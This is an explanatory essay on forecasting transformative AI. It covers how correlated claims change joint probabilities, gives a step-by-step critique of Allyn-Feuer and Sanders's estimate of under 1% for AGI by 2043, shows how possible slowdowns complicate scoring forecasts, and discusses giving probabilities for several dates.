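0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30

The four claims may not be independent, in which case the probability that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 0.6. It can't exceed 0.6, because that is the probability of the least likely claim, the one about speed. It reaches 0.6 if the other three are true whenever that claim is. It is 0 if no two claims ever fail together. Their chances of failure are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so exactly one claim would then fail in every possible future.

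A shared cause pushes the answer up. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research keeps advancing quickly or slows down, and that the claims are independent within each case:

| Claim | If research advances | If research slows | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smarter | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Cheap | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Powerful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

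The forecaster's individual probabilities haven't changed, but the chance of all four has risen from 30 to 41 per cent.

There is good reason to expect these forecasts to be linked. Genewein and colleagues point out that better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms allow both larger training runs and more running copies of a model. Better hardware and algorithms also make a given ability cheaper. Cheap copies would give AI more power because there could be so many of them, and copies that did AI research would speed up change.

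Some links between the forecasts are negative, meaning that if one comes true, another becomes less likely. The most capable models may need so much computing power that they stay expensive. If AI became powerful enough to frighten governments, they might slow it down. The positive links seem stronger, so the probability that all the forecasts come true is probably higher than the product of their separate probabilities, but nobody has measured the links well enough to say by how much.

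Extra detail can only make a forecast less likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario offers specific hypotheses even when it is unlikely as a whole.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the best case for giving a joint forecast very low confidence, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their paper was an entry in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour and is already deployed at scale. This excludes an expensive superhuman AI and a cheap one with large gaps in its ability. Their forecast is therefore close to a joint forecast that AI will be capable, cheap and powerful by 2043.

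They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
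| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

One objection is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Someone who judges each of ten steps 70 per cent likely, when 80 per cent would be right, gets 3 per cent instead of 11. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this, but replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. They also noted that some links between steps make success less likely, since people have more reason to regulate AI or fight over it when transformative AGI is close. That is a good point, and people who say the steps "go together" often forget it.

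Even so, they probably understated the links between the technical steps. Researchers have to run an algorithm on computers they can afford in order to invent it and know that it works. If human-level AI needed a million times more computing power than anybody had, the first step would probably fail. Once the first step has succeeded, the computing power required is likely to be on the low side, and the chance of getting below $25 an hour should be well above what a general estimate based on the human brain implies. If the AI needs little computing power, the fifth step also becomes easier, because the world needs fewer new chips and power stations.

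Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may also have missed alternative routes. They thought AI would have to learn faster than people because many human skills take years of practice, but a company could train one model slowly and then copy it. If two independent routes each have a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their steps are generic enough to cover different routes, which is truer of the need for electricity than of the need to learn quickly.

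Evidence since 2023 has also changed the estimate for the cost step. Running a present model for an hour costs about $7 at a plausible price. Present models can't do nearly all valuable work, and a model that could might cost far more, but the 16 per cent given to this step now looks low. If a reader raises the probabilities of the five technical steps to 80, 80, 60, 70 and 80 per cent and leaves the other five unchanged, the overall forecast rises to about 8 per cent, twenty times the original estimate.

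That is still below 10 per cent, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned it would probably be, because the five ways to derail progress leave only a 38 per cent chance of success even if all the technology works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 0.4 per cent is too low, but their method is a useful check on anybody who gives transformative AGI by 2043 a 90 per cent chance, because that person has to say which of these steps are nearly certain and why. The estimate isn't a reason to doubt that AI will become smarter than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI was likely eventually, and one of them worked at OpenAI.

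### What will happen and what would happen

Many forecasts about AI assume that nobody will slow it down, which became doubtful in 2026. Axios reported that in August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development that proposes legislation. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by tracking how well its models predict text, which could help companies pace development.

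So far the effect on long-range forecasts has been small, because a two-week pause barely changes a forecast about 2030 and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. An international agreement to stop training larger models would change such forecasts a great deal.

When a slowdown is possible, one forecast can mean three different numbers. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027 if nobody intervened, but governments or companies find AI so alarming that they stop it in 30 of those 50. In the other 50 futures, progress is slower, and they intervene in only five.

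- The chance that it would arrive if unimpeded is 50 per cent.
- The chance that it will arrive is 20 per cent.
- Among the 65 futures without a slowdown, it arrives in 20, or 31 per cent.

The last figure is lower than the first because people are less likely to intervene when progress is slow, so futures without intervention include more of those with slow progress. Astral Codex Ten calls this gap between conditional and causal questions a known flaw in standard conditional forecasting. It also makes forecasts like the AI Futures Project's hard to score. The forecast will have failed if nobody slows AI down and no such researcher arrives in 2027, but if governments intervene, nobody will know for certain what would have happened otherwise.

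Forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown in AI development has to be before their forecast no longer applies. Otherwise, a forecaster who was wrong for other reasons could blame a two-week pause.

### Confidence without a date

A person can be confident that something will happen without knowing when. The If Anyone Builds It page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. The page classes predicting whether a technology will come as easy and predicting the exact date as hard. The contrast is sound, though the first kind of prediction can also be hard, as it is for cheap fusion reactors.

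A forecast that AI will surpass the best experts before some distant date deserves more confidence than one that names a year. If this will happen once effective compute has grown by a factor of between a hundred and a million, and effective compute grows between fourfold and twentyfold a year, it will take between about a year and a half and ten years. A forecast of 2028 could easily be off by eight years. A forecast of "before 2040" is true in every case, as long as growth continues and a lack of computing power is what limits AI.

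Forecast dates can change a lot in a few years. According to If Anyone Builds It, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It then moved earlier again before slipping back to October 2032. Todd's benchmark forecasts were also wrong, in his case too low, but he argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

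A forecast that AI will eventually surpass people may deserve 90 per cent confidence, but without a date it is little help to someone deciding whether to start a seven-year medical degree. Forecasters can instead give a probability for each of several dates, such as 20 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2033 and 80 per cent by 2050. If AI hasn't surpassed people by 2033, the forecaster can't then claim to have expected it only later, and a reader planning for 2033 can see that the forecaster considers both outcomes equally likely by then.
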